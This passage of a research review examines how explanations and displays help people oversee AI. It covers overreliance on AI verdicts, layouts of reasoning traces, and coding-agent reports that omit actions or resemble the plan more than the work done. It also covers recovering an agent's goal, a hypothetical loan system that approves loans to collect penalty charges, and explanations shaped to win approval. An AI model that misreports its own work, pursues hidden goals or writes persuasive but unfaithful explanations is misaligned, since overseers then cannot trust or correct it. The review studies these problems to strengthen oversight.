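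Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and made no detectable difference when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right, but far less accurate when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Most of that change was a shift in their decision criterion, meaning they became much more willing to go along with the AI. People still overrelied on the AI when a confidence score was added to this display. A verdict with only a confidence score also led to overreliance (p = 0.042), but a verdict alone had no significant effect.

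The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts is better established than the benefit from showing evidence. The p-value of 0.023 for that benefit comes from one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Overall, showing evidence did significantly better than showing the debate or verdicts with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

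The debate did not help raters when the AI was right, and it did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. This resembles the earlier results for two-sided explanations, which mostly cancelled the persuasive effect of a one-sided argument. Jain and colleagues note that the debate was twice as long as the next longest display, so raters may have ignored it. They also had not trained the model to argue both sides. A shorter, better-argued debate might help more.

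Showing less did not save time. Raters were slower with every display than with no help, and slowest when they saw only the search results. They also took much longer with the evidence display than with no help, perhaps because they opened the linked pages.

Which display works best also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with showing evidence alone, showing reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If those rates held for other sentences, the fuller display would give higher accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. If a missed error is five times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold rises to about 93%.

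### Practised raters

The benefit of evidence shrank when raters had stronger incentives or more experience. In one variation, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus, those who saw evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce overreliance on reasoning with verdicts, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that a bonus reduced overreliance in mazes. People who check a maze solution can easily see whether it crosses a wall, but even careful readers can accept a plausible but wrong account of the evidence.

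In a follow-up experiment, raters who saw evidence scored 75.1% on the same 280 sentences. Combining their majority judgements with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters from the first experiment (p = 0.001). Much of the gain may come from practice rather than the evidence, because the follow-up was open to people who had already taken part.

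The raters in the last wave came from the same pool and had more experience checking facts. Without help, they scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, about as well as earlier raters with evidence. Seeing the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing everything, including the reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

People who can find good sources themselves gain little when an AI finds them, and they have more to lose by deferring to it. Loan officers are also experienced, so the last wave may be a better guide to their work than the first. Its results suggest that hiding the verdict from skilled overseers is useful mainly because it avoids harm.

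### Why evidence alone might work

Several explanations fit these results. An AI can find good sources and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. Hiding the conclusion then removes the mistake and keeps the sources. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as right or wrong only by its final verdict, so some of the evidence in the "wrong" cases may have been sound. Raters also had no verdict to defer to, so they had to decide what the quotations showed.

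Raters also seem to have benefited from the AI's judgement about which passages were relevant, even without its judgement about what was true. The search results alone brought no significant gain, but adding the quoted passages did. However, an AI that picks the passages can mislead people by omission. The system checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, but it could not check whether the AI had passed over a better source.

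The earlier results for links to sources (Kim and colleagues) and Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) are consistent with this one. All three studies concern factual questions, where a reader can compare the answer with a source independent of the AI.

### Decisions that cannot be looked up

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Showing evidence without a verdict belongs to the first group, but people often need the second kind of help to catch a misaligned decision.

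Showing only the evidence would work very well for the misread income, because the officer would see the €3,100 on the payslip before seeing any recommendation. For the original applicant, it would confirm that she deserves the loan, but not show that the system also approves people because of their postcode.

To reveal that, the display would have to include evidence about the system. The bank could run the system on altered copies of the file and show the officer the results without commentary. For this applicant, the system might approve a copy with a bad record and a favoured postcode, but refuse it when the postcode is ordinary. The officer could then see that the postcode made the difference. Jain and colleagues did not test anything like this, and somebody would still have to choose which copies to run.

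Withholding the verdict is also harder when the overseer's job is to approve or reject it. A bank could show the evidence first and the recommendation afterwards, but an officer who agrees with the system may not check any further. Sending people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, as in the DeepMind experiments, could mean they never see the misaligned decisions. The system that favours late payers, for example, has learned from thousands of profitable loans and may approve the next one with high confidence.

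## How should a model's written reasoning be laid out for checking?

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and many products show users this reasoning or a summary of it. In the DeepMind experiments, people who saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts missed more of its errors than people who saw only its evidence. A better layout might make errors in the reasoning easier to find.

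A reasoning trace is a chain of steps that together are supposed to be enough to establish the answer. Suppose a language model reviews a loan application. It writes that the applicant earns €3,100 a month, that the repayments would be €930, that this is 30% of her income, that the bank's limit is 35%, and that she can therefore afford the loan. The conclusion holds if every step is true and follows from the earlier ones. If any step fails, the trace no longer supports the answer, even if the answer happens to be right. The overseer has to find the bad step or establish that there isn't one, which gets harder as traces get longer. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a trace of five steps is sound 95% of the time, but one of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

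Checking the steps will not expose every fault. An argument for lending to a late payer can be sound at every step and never mention penalty charges. The written reasoning also may not report what actually produced the answer. The experiments on layout concern mistakes in arithmetic, logic and research, not misaligned decisions.

### The usual layouts

| Layout | How it would present the loan calculation |
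|---|---|
| Plain steps | Works through the income, repayments, percentage and limit in order |
| Plan, then execution | Lists the steps it will take, then carries them out |
| Subproblems | Asks and answers "what share of her income would the repayments take?", then "is that within the limit?" |
| Template | States a general method for judging affordability, then fills in her figures |
| Summary | Gives the conclusion and main reasons, without every step |
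| Interactive graph | Joins boxes for the figures with arrows for the calculations, and lets the reader step through them |

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of their models' reasoning in their user interfaces, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw reasoning. A reader can't check a step that the summary leaves out, though people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers about equally often with summaries and full traces.

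### Plain steps against plans

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested six layouts on 50 participants from university classes. GPT-5 solved each problem six times, with a different prompt for each layout. The researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly every time, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the traces. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six layouts, some with errors and some without. Participants could name the faulty step, answer "no error", or say they could not tell.

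| Layout | Noticed an error | Named the right step | False alarms | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 people |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
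| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

("Noticed" and "false alarms" include people who said they could not tell. The third column covers only people who named a step.)

People located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms when the reasoning was laid out in plain steps. The most popular layout was a plan followed by its execution, but people who saw it named the wrong step almost half the time.

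People noticed that something was wrong between 92% and 96% of the time with all six layouts, including the direct answer. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.8 with plain steps and 2.6 with plans, while the response criterion (c) fell from 0.02 to −0.43. Plans may therefore have made people slightly more inclined to suspect an error without making them much worse at telling sound traces from faulty ones. Plain steps would add little for an officer who only has to accept or reject a decision, but they would be more useful to one who has to correct it or tell the developers what went wrong.

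Plans and templates may make errors harder to locate because the same content appears twice. If a plan contains a false assumption, the assumption comes up again when the model carries out the plan, and a reader could reasonably mark either place as the error.

These percentages are based on small numbers of answers. The difference in false alarms between plain steps and plans is only three answers. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, with p ≈ 0.004 on an exact test that treats the answers as independent. But six layouts make 15 possible pairs, and a strict correction for 15 comparisons raises p to about 0.06.

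Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could spot an error by remembering a correct version, which an overseer normally can't do. On one of the three sets of problems, which tested factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and template layouts, so the scores for those two layouts cover a different mix of errors from the rest. This difference does not affect the comparison of plain steps with plans.

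### When an interactive graph beat plain text

Plain text was the worst of four layouts tested in an earlier experiment, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The analysis covered 125 students, who each used one layout to check ten solutions to school mathematics problems and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

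| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts led to higher accuracy than plain text, both in judging solutions and in finding the step. The result was clearest for the graph (p = 0.003 for judging solutions and p < 0.001 for finding the step). No pair of layouts differed significantly in time.

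However, nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any group. The first column is therefore weak evidence about false alarms, and a layout that only made people more suspicious would have raised those scores. The second column is better evidence, because general suspicion does not help a student find the faulty step. The paper also gives the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and response time, which is probably a reporting error.

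### Interaction, length or structure?

These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Lim and colleagues used a separate prompt for each layout, which changed what the model wrote, while Zhou and colleagues displayed the same content in different ways. A plan written by the model adds text to read, but a graph of an existing solution doesn't have to.

The interactive layouts organised reasoning very differently, as text, pseudocode or a graph, but their results did not differ significantly, so structure alone does not explain the gain from them. All three had a summary of the given figures beside the problem, a consistent colour for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps, which spare the reader from searching back through the text for a number. Zhou and colleagues did not test these aids separately, so the colours and the summary may have helped more than the buttons.

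Interaction did not help in another experiment, where it came with much more text. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model write each step so that a reader could check it without reading the rest of the trace. Each step included its goal, its premises and a partial result, and readers could click on a step to see which others it depended on. Repeating the context made the output about three times as long as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

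Eighty people then checked four solutions each, two right and two wrong, and could send a correction to the model. Those with the interactive layout found it easier to use and more useful, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with plain steps. Neither this difference nor the difference in successful corrections (36% against 60%) was significant. The correction figures leave out anyone who never recognised a wrong solution. With the interactive layout, 13 of 37 people recognised at least one, compared with 24 of 43 with plain steps (p ≈ 0.06 in a simple test). The model wrote the two groups' solutions separately, so the errors may have been harder to see in one version.

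One interpretation is that interactive aids help when they leave the text unchanged, but that the extra reading cancels the benefit when they add to it. Another is that interactive displays make people more suspicious, which raises scores when 90% of solutions are wrong but not when half are. Researchers could test which interpretation is right by showing the same reasoning in short and long versions, each with and without the interactive aids, and making half of the solutions correct.

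### Where readers get lost

The traces in these experiments typically had three to seven steps. Traces from recent reasoning models can exceed 100 steps and include false starts, doubts and corrections. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about how they look for errors in such traces. Some first read the opening plan and judged whether it was reasonable. Others went to the main assumptions and results, or looked for repetition, which they took as a sign of difficulty. The users lost track when the model revised an earlier claim or jumped to a new line of reasoning, because they could no longer connect a conclusion to its premises. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

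Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that checks the factual claims in a trace against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. One mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace. She followed the red lines back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but did not reduce it.

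Another participant examined a trace about baseball statistics. The model recalled a figure, marked it as uncertain, and later used it as fact without checking it. It also gathered statistics on one candidate player, then dropped him without making the comparison. Reading one step at a time is a poor way to catch either fault, because the later use of the figure looks fine by itself and the missing comparison doesn't appear in any step.

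The tool found about 80% of the errors in a test set, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Overseers would have to dismiss most of its warnings. They might also stop reading the steps it had not flagged, as the students in Skitka's study missed events that their aid did not flag. Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it highly for locating errors, but Chen and colleagues' study had no comparison group. Some participants found the graph hard to read where many lines crossed, so the advantage of graphs for short calculations may not extend to traces of 100 steps.

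### When the trace records hours of work

An AI agent's trace also records actions, such as searching the web, editing files or placing orders. The picture of a chain fits actions less well, because a wrong step in a calculation matters for the answer it leads to, while deleting the wrong file does harm even if the final answer is right. The overseer therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its result. Few people will read the whole trace, so most will rely on the agent's closing report.

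*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs from 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. A report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The first figure understates what the reports cover, because the method matched each claim to at most one action, while a sentence such as "I updated the tests" may cover dozens. A good summary also omits routine steps. More worryingly, reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction than in others. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it did.

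People can miss an agent's errors even when they have the full record of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a technology company, on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could read descriptions of every action and look at screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the cart held only two.

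The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. One was a flowchart of the sequence of actions, and another was a written answer that linked its claims to screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong results identified | Right results identified |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of actions | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
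| Answer linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

People who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the sequence of actions, which can be sensible even when a figure is wrong. A list of assumptions can show directly that the agent guessed the youth price. But the groups are small, and each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand.

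The third study tested a full interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

In practice, software would have to produce such lists from the agent's log. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) split the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, their system records whether the agent is acting as if it has met a requirement, and whether anything in the log supports that. If the aquarium agent calculates a saving without having found a youth price, the system should label that requirement "ungrounded". On 32 traces, the system's reports matched 82% of the entries in a human annotator's version under a strict scoring rule. When the researchers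 simply asked a language model to fill in the same form, its answers matched 6%.

Vineis and colleagues measured how accurate the reports were, not whether readers caught more errors with them. Their labels also have a gap, because the system accepts the agent's own notes as evidence. If the agent had written down its guess at the youth price, the label could have changed to "self grounded", which counts as a match between behaviour and evidence. An overseer would need to treat that label as a warning.

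*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a related benchmark, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not flag to the user, and point to the evidence in the log. These choices include assumptions the agent made when the instructions were incomplete, and departures from clear instructions. An overseer may be able to excuse the assumptions, but the departures can be a sign that the agent is pursuing something other than what the user asked for.

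## Can an explanation reveal that an agent has the wrong goal?

A wrong goal is harder to see than a wrong answer. An overseer can check an answer against the facts of the case, but an agent pursuing a wrong goal may take many sensible steps before it does anything objectionable.

Most experiments on this problem use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function scores the results of the agent's actions. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, to maximise the agent's total score over time. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as the bank's developers did when they scored past loans by profit. The agent may also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

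Several goals can fit the same action. Suppose the officer suspects that the loan system seeks penalty charges instead of safe repayment. The system would approve a wealthy applicant who always pays on time under either goal, so the officer learns nothing from such approvals. But if a system seeking charges would approve 90% of late payers and one seeking repayment would approve only 30%, then by Bayes' rule each approval of a late payer triples the odds that the system is seeking charges. An explanation can help by showing the officer what the system would do, or what it expects to gain, in cases where the two goals lead to different decisions.

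### A robot that explains its trade-offs

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether explanations help people notice that a robot's priorities differ from their own. The robot delivers packages in a building and picks the route with the lowest total cost:

cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

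The weights k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the robot's priorities. Intrusiveness depends on how far the route runs through private areas. The explanation compares the chosen route with up to three others, each better on one measure but worse on another. It follows a template that begins "I could", continues with "However" and ends with "I decided not to do that because". For example, the robot could arrive five minutes sooner by another route, but it rejects that route because the time saved is not worth 0.4 more expected collisions.

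Such a comparison limits what the robot's weights can be. If a second costs $1, five minutes cost $300, so the robot must price a collision at $750 or more. Someone who prices a collision at $500 would put the cost of the extra collisions at only $200 and take the faster route. That person can tell that the robot has the wrong priorities. They still don't know the exact weight, because a robot that priced a collision at $5,000 could give the same explanation.

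The analysis covered 99 people, each given a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. They judged three proposed routes, deciding whether each was the best available by those prices. Half of the routes in the study were the best, and the robot had planned the rest with randomly chosen weights that did not match the person's list. Everyone saw the route on a map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 people also saw the explanation.

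The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). They were only 0.36 times as high for misaligned routes as for aligned ones. In the fitted model, the log-odds of a correct judgement are

0.75 + 1.34 × e − 1.01 × m

where e is 1 if the person saw the explanation and m is 1 if the route was misaligned. Sukkerd and colleagues do not convert these coefficients into percentages. The table does so for a typical person and route, and then applies the formulas for sensitivity and criterion.

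| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned route judged correctly | 44% | 75% |
| Aligned route judged correctly | 68% | 89% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| Criterion, c | 0.31 | 0.28 |

This is a much larger gain in sensitivity than Palod and colleagues found with two-sided explanations or reasoning traces. The steady criterion is partly assumed, since the model gives the explanation the same effect on both kinds of route. Sukkerd and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, but with 297 judgements in all, they could have missed one.

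People were about equally confident on aligned and misaligned routes, so without the explanation they had little sense that they were getting more than half of the misaligned routes wrong. In this case, the explanation raised accuracy as well as confidence, which rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The experiment does not show that the contrast itself helped, because the explanation also listed alternative routes and their consequences, which participants without the explanation did not see. Participants could have used a calculator to compare the alternatives and ignored the robot's reasons. A plain list of good routes might have worked just as well, but Sukkerd and colleagues did not test that or any other form of explanation.

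The template also covers only the objectives the designer listed. If the robot had an unlisted preference for routes past its charging station, the explanation would still include only time, collisions and intrusiveness. And few overseers have worked out how much weight they give to each thing that matters to them.

### Identifying an agent's goal

A more direct test is to ask people what the agent's goal is. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with the video game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward function. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points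 for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

One hundred people answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. For each question, they saw a moment from the game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

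| Explanation | Goal identified | Ease of identifying the goal | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (highlights what most influenced the next action) | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

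The ratings did not track accuracy. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although their accuracy with them was second highest. When people said they were "very confident" after reading about the next action, they were right only 21% of the time.

The expected rewards helped people mainly with one of the four goals. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs.

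People who saw descriptions of the next action had to fill a gap in the evidence, and they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, more than any other goal. They were therefore right 46.5% of the time when survival was the goal, but only about 23% of the time on average for the other three. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that the agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than to lose. Loan officers may also charitably assume that the system approved the late payer because he always pays in the end.

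Even people who saw the videos often got the agent's goal wrong. They identified the goal of the agent hunting pills and ghosts 69% of the time, but missed that of the agent trying to lose a life more than half the time. Towers and colleagues had no group that simply watched the agent play, so the videos from training may be no better than ordinary footage. The task was easier than real oversight in one respect, because people knew that the true goal was one of four.

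### Splitting the reward into parts

The expected rewards in that experiment did not show where the points would come from. Another method, reward decomposition, gives a separate forecast for each source of reward. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, then

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the sources. The following invented figures show what a bank could learn from this about two approvals.

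| Expected from approving the loan | Late payer | Punctual payer |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | €200 | €300 |
| Penalty charges | €350 | €0 |
| Losses from default | −€300 | −€50 |
| Total | €250 | €250 |

The totals are the same, and both applicants get a loan. But without the charges, lending to the late payer would lose €100 on average, so a profit-seeking system approves him only because of the charges. An officer who saw this table could spot the objectionable goal from a single decision. This works only if the developers separated charges from interest. If they trained the system on total profit, it has no separate forecast of charges to show.

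In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people charts of this kind for agents that drove on a simulated highway or played Pacman. For each pair of reward sources, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, people judged which one the agent prioritized. The charts improved their accuracy in both settings (127 and 159 participants), while video summaries of decisive moments helped only in Pacman. The charts made people more accurate than the videos did, but not more confident or satisfied.

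Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, added a comparison by showing videos of how the agent's car continued after its chosen action and how it would have continued, from the same moment on the highway, after its second choice. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of display. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation.

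| Display | Priorities identified, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without explanations | 31% | – |
| Video of both futures | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| Video and chart together | 64% | 63% |

The combination worked better than either explanation alone (p < 0.001 in both studies). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their results, but the first study does not have this problem. The combined display also included information that the separate explanations did not. Its chart covered the rejected action as well as the chosen one, so people could compare what the agent expected from each.

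Again, people did not prefer what helped them. In the second study, 57% ranked the video first, although they scored lowest with it, and 53% ranked the combination last.

### Counterfactuals for faulty agents

A counterfactual for a game-playing agent can be an altered image of the game in which the agent would act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tested whether such images help people find a faulty agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. One agent could not see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal agent, and people had trouble telling the two apart by watching them play.

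Sixty people first watched a video of each agent and tried to pick out the faulty one. They then studied 20 screenshots, each paired with a counterfactual image with the differences highlighted, and tried again. Half the participants saw images that a neural network had generated by changing the original as little as possible. The others saw the most similar real moment, from 25 million recorded frames, in which the agent had acted differently.

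| | Generated images | Nearest real images |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent, before | 57% | 63% |
| Found the faulty agent, after | 90% | 47% |
| Named the fault, before | 0% | 0% |
| Named the fault, after | 60% | 17% |

The generated images helped a great deal, but the real ones did not, and the fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance. Real images often differed from the original in many ways, for instance with extra aliens on the far side of the screen, so people could not tell which difference mattered. Extra time and practice cannot explain the gap between the two groups, because both had the same amount.

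The counterfactual images generated for the faulty agent never moved the ship, a clue that the agent ignored it. Noticing this kind of fault takes many images, because any single counterfactual leaves most of the screen unchanged. The fault was also in what the agent could see, not in its goal.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing goals in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three Pacman agents, rewarding one according to the game's normal scoring, which favours eating ghosts after they turn blue, one only for eating power pills, and one for every step it survived. People saw five important moments from each agent's play and named the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They could score one point per agent.

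The average score was 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with images from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with images from a new method. People who saw the new images scored significantly higher than those who saw no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) or the older images (p = 0.038). For the three Pacman agents, 46% to 59% of the new images led the agent to take the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% of the older ones. The analysis included only 23 people who saw the new images, after seven exclusions.

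People then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game. Those who had seen counterfactuals chose no better than those who had not, although they understood the agents' strategies better. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowing the game. For example, hunting blue ghosts can earn more points than surviving longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

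In two other experiments, people diagnosed failures they already knew about. In Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), *ACTER*, 60 people studied ten car crashes on a simulated highway. For each crash, one group saw a sequence of actions that would have avoided it. The other group learned only which action could have been changed, not what the car should have done instead. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations.

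The two groups did about equally well. They identified the action to change 42.6% and 42.2% of the time, and found a way to prevent the crash 17.0% and 18.5% of the time. Yet people who had seen the full counterfactuals found them more useful and were more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that following a chain of actions may have been too hard for non-experts. The experiment tested what people had learned from earlier explanations, so a counterfactual about the crash itself might still help.

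Counterfactual images did help people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made a simulated robot fail to make coffee by moving, blocking or removing an object. Seventy people watched it fail and saw four snapshots from the attempt. Some also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of how the world would have had to look for the robot to act correctly.

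People with these images identified what had changed 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for people without them and about 6% for guessing. The images helped least when the missing object was not needed for the recipe (27% with images, 3% without). The robot had the right goal and failed because its surroundings had changed, so the result concerns mistakes rather than wrong goals. The images also nearly gave away the answer, because people could spot a missing stove, for example, by comparing the pictures of the expected and real kitchens.

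### Looking ahead and making comparisons

Towers and colleagues' results suggest that explanations should cover more than the agent's next action. The two displays that covered the agent's future ranked first and second, while the two that explained only its next action did about as well as guessing. But the four displays also differed in format (a video, a chart with text, a sentence and an image), and the one showing expected rewards worked well for only one goal.

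A comparison can also help without showing what would happen next. Huber and colleagues' altered images did not show this, but people who saw the new ones scored about twice as high as people who saw none. But adding a comparison does not always help, as the crash experiment showed. The explanations that worked best for identifying priorities, those of Sukkerd and colleagues and the combined display of Amitai and colleagues, compared future outcomes, so neither experiment can separate the effect of comparing from the effect of looking ahead.

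Whether an explanation looks ahead or compares options may matter less than whether it shows something that would differ between the possible goals. In Ms. Pacman, "move left" is compatible with almost any goal. Looking ahead helps because agents with different goals can take the same step but often end up in different places 40 steps later. A comparison helps if an agent with another goal would have chosen the rejected option. The robot's faster route was such an option for people who gave little weight to collisions.

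Amitai and colleagues found some evidence for this in a further experiment that varied how they chose which moments to explain. Every kind of explanation helped when the moments were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were less so. Designers of oversight displays may therefore need to put as much effort into selecting cases as into explaining them. For the bank, that would mean showing the officer both approvals of late payers and refusals of safer applicants who would never pay a charge.

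This remains a conjecture drawn from separate experiments. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) found no earlier study that compared explanation methods directly on a controlled set of malfunctions. They propose a benchmark in which an AI coding agent uses each method to diagnose and repair deliberately broken agents. Some of the broken agents would pursue the wrong goal, such as a traffic controller that switches its lights rapidly, which raises the flow of cars per second but lengthens the queues. The proposal has no results yet, and a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person.

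### Goals that nobody has listed

Participants in all of these experiments were told which goals, objects or reward sources to consider. Overseers of a language model usually have no such list, and the model's replies can reflect many objectives at once. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* that people cannot track subtle changes across thousands of outputs well enough to identify the objectives themselves.

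The tool Obj-Disco compares a model's replies at successive stages of training. Another language model describes what has changed, for example that the replies have become more concise. Obj-Disco keeps the description that best accounts for the part of the reward not yet explained, then repeats the process. This produces a short list of weighted objectives, each with sample replies. On popular open-source reward models, these lists captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, the tool found that training had made a model more permissive in discussing illegal acts, a change that other methods rarely detected.

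The tool needs the reward signal and saved copies of the model from throughout training, so it suits developers and auditors better than someone reviewing individual replies. Even a good list may not be enough for the reader. Rachum and colleagues describe a related problem in AuditBench, a 2026 test in which AI investigators look for hidden behaviour in language models. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the investigators. Participants in Towers and colleagues' experiment had a complete list of possible goals, but they chose the right one only 53% of the time even with the best explanation.

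## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

An explanation can expose a wrong goal or an improper factor only if it is accurate, and readers usually have no guarantee that it is. It can be wrong about the case or the system, and its wording may reflect what readers like to hear.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

An explanation may misstate the facts of the case. If it cites a monthly income of €31,000 and the payslip shows €3,100, the loan officer can find the error by comparing the two.

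An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what drove the decision. For example, an applicant has a good record, a low income and a favoured postcode, and under the original loan rule the system approves her only because of the postcode. If a language model then writes "approved because of her good record", the officer won't find anything wrong by rereading the sentence, because the record is good and bank policy allows it as a reason. This is worse than a true but selective explanation, because her record did not contribute to the approval.

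An explanation may also be shaped to please the reader. A system that is rewarded when officers sign off its decisions may learn to write whatever they tend to sign. Such an explanation need not contain any false statements. Officers can't reliably recognise it from the text, because a persuasive case for a bad decision reads much like one for a good decision.

An explanation can be wrong about the case and still be faithful to how the system made its decision. Suppose an explanation reads "Approved because her income is €31,000." The applicant's income is not €31,000, but the system did use that figure. This is the most useful explanation the officer could get, because it lets the officer see the wrong figure. A tool that corrected the figure before displaying it would hide the mistake.

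### Wrong explanations of correct advice

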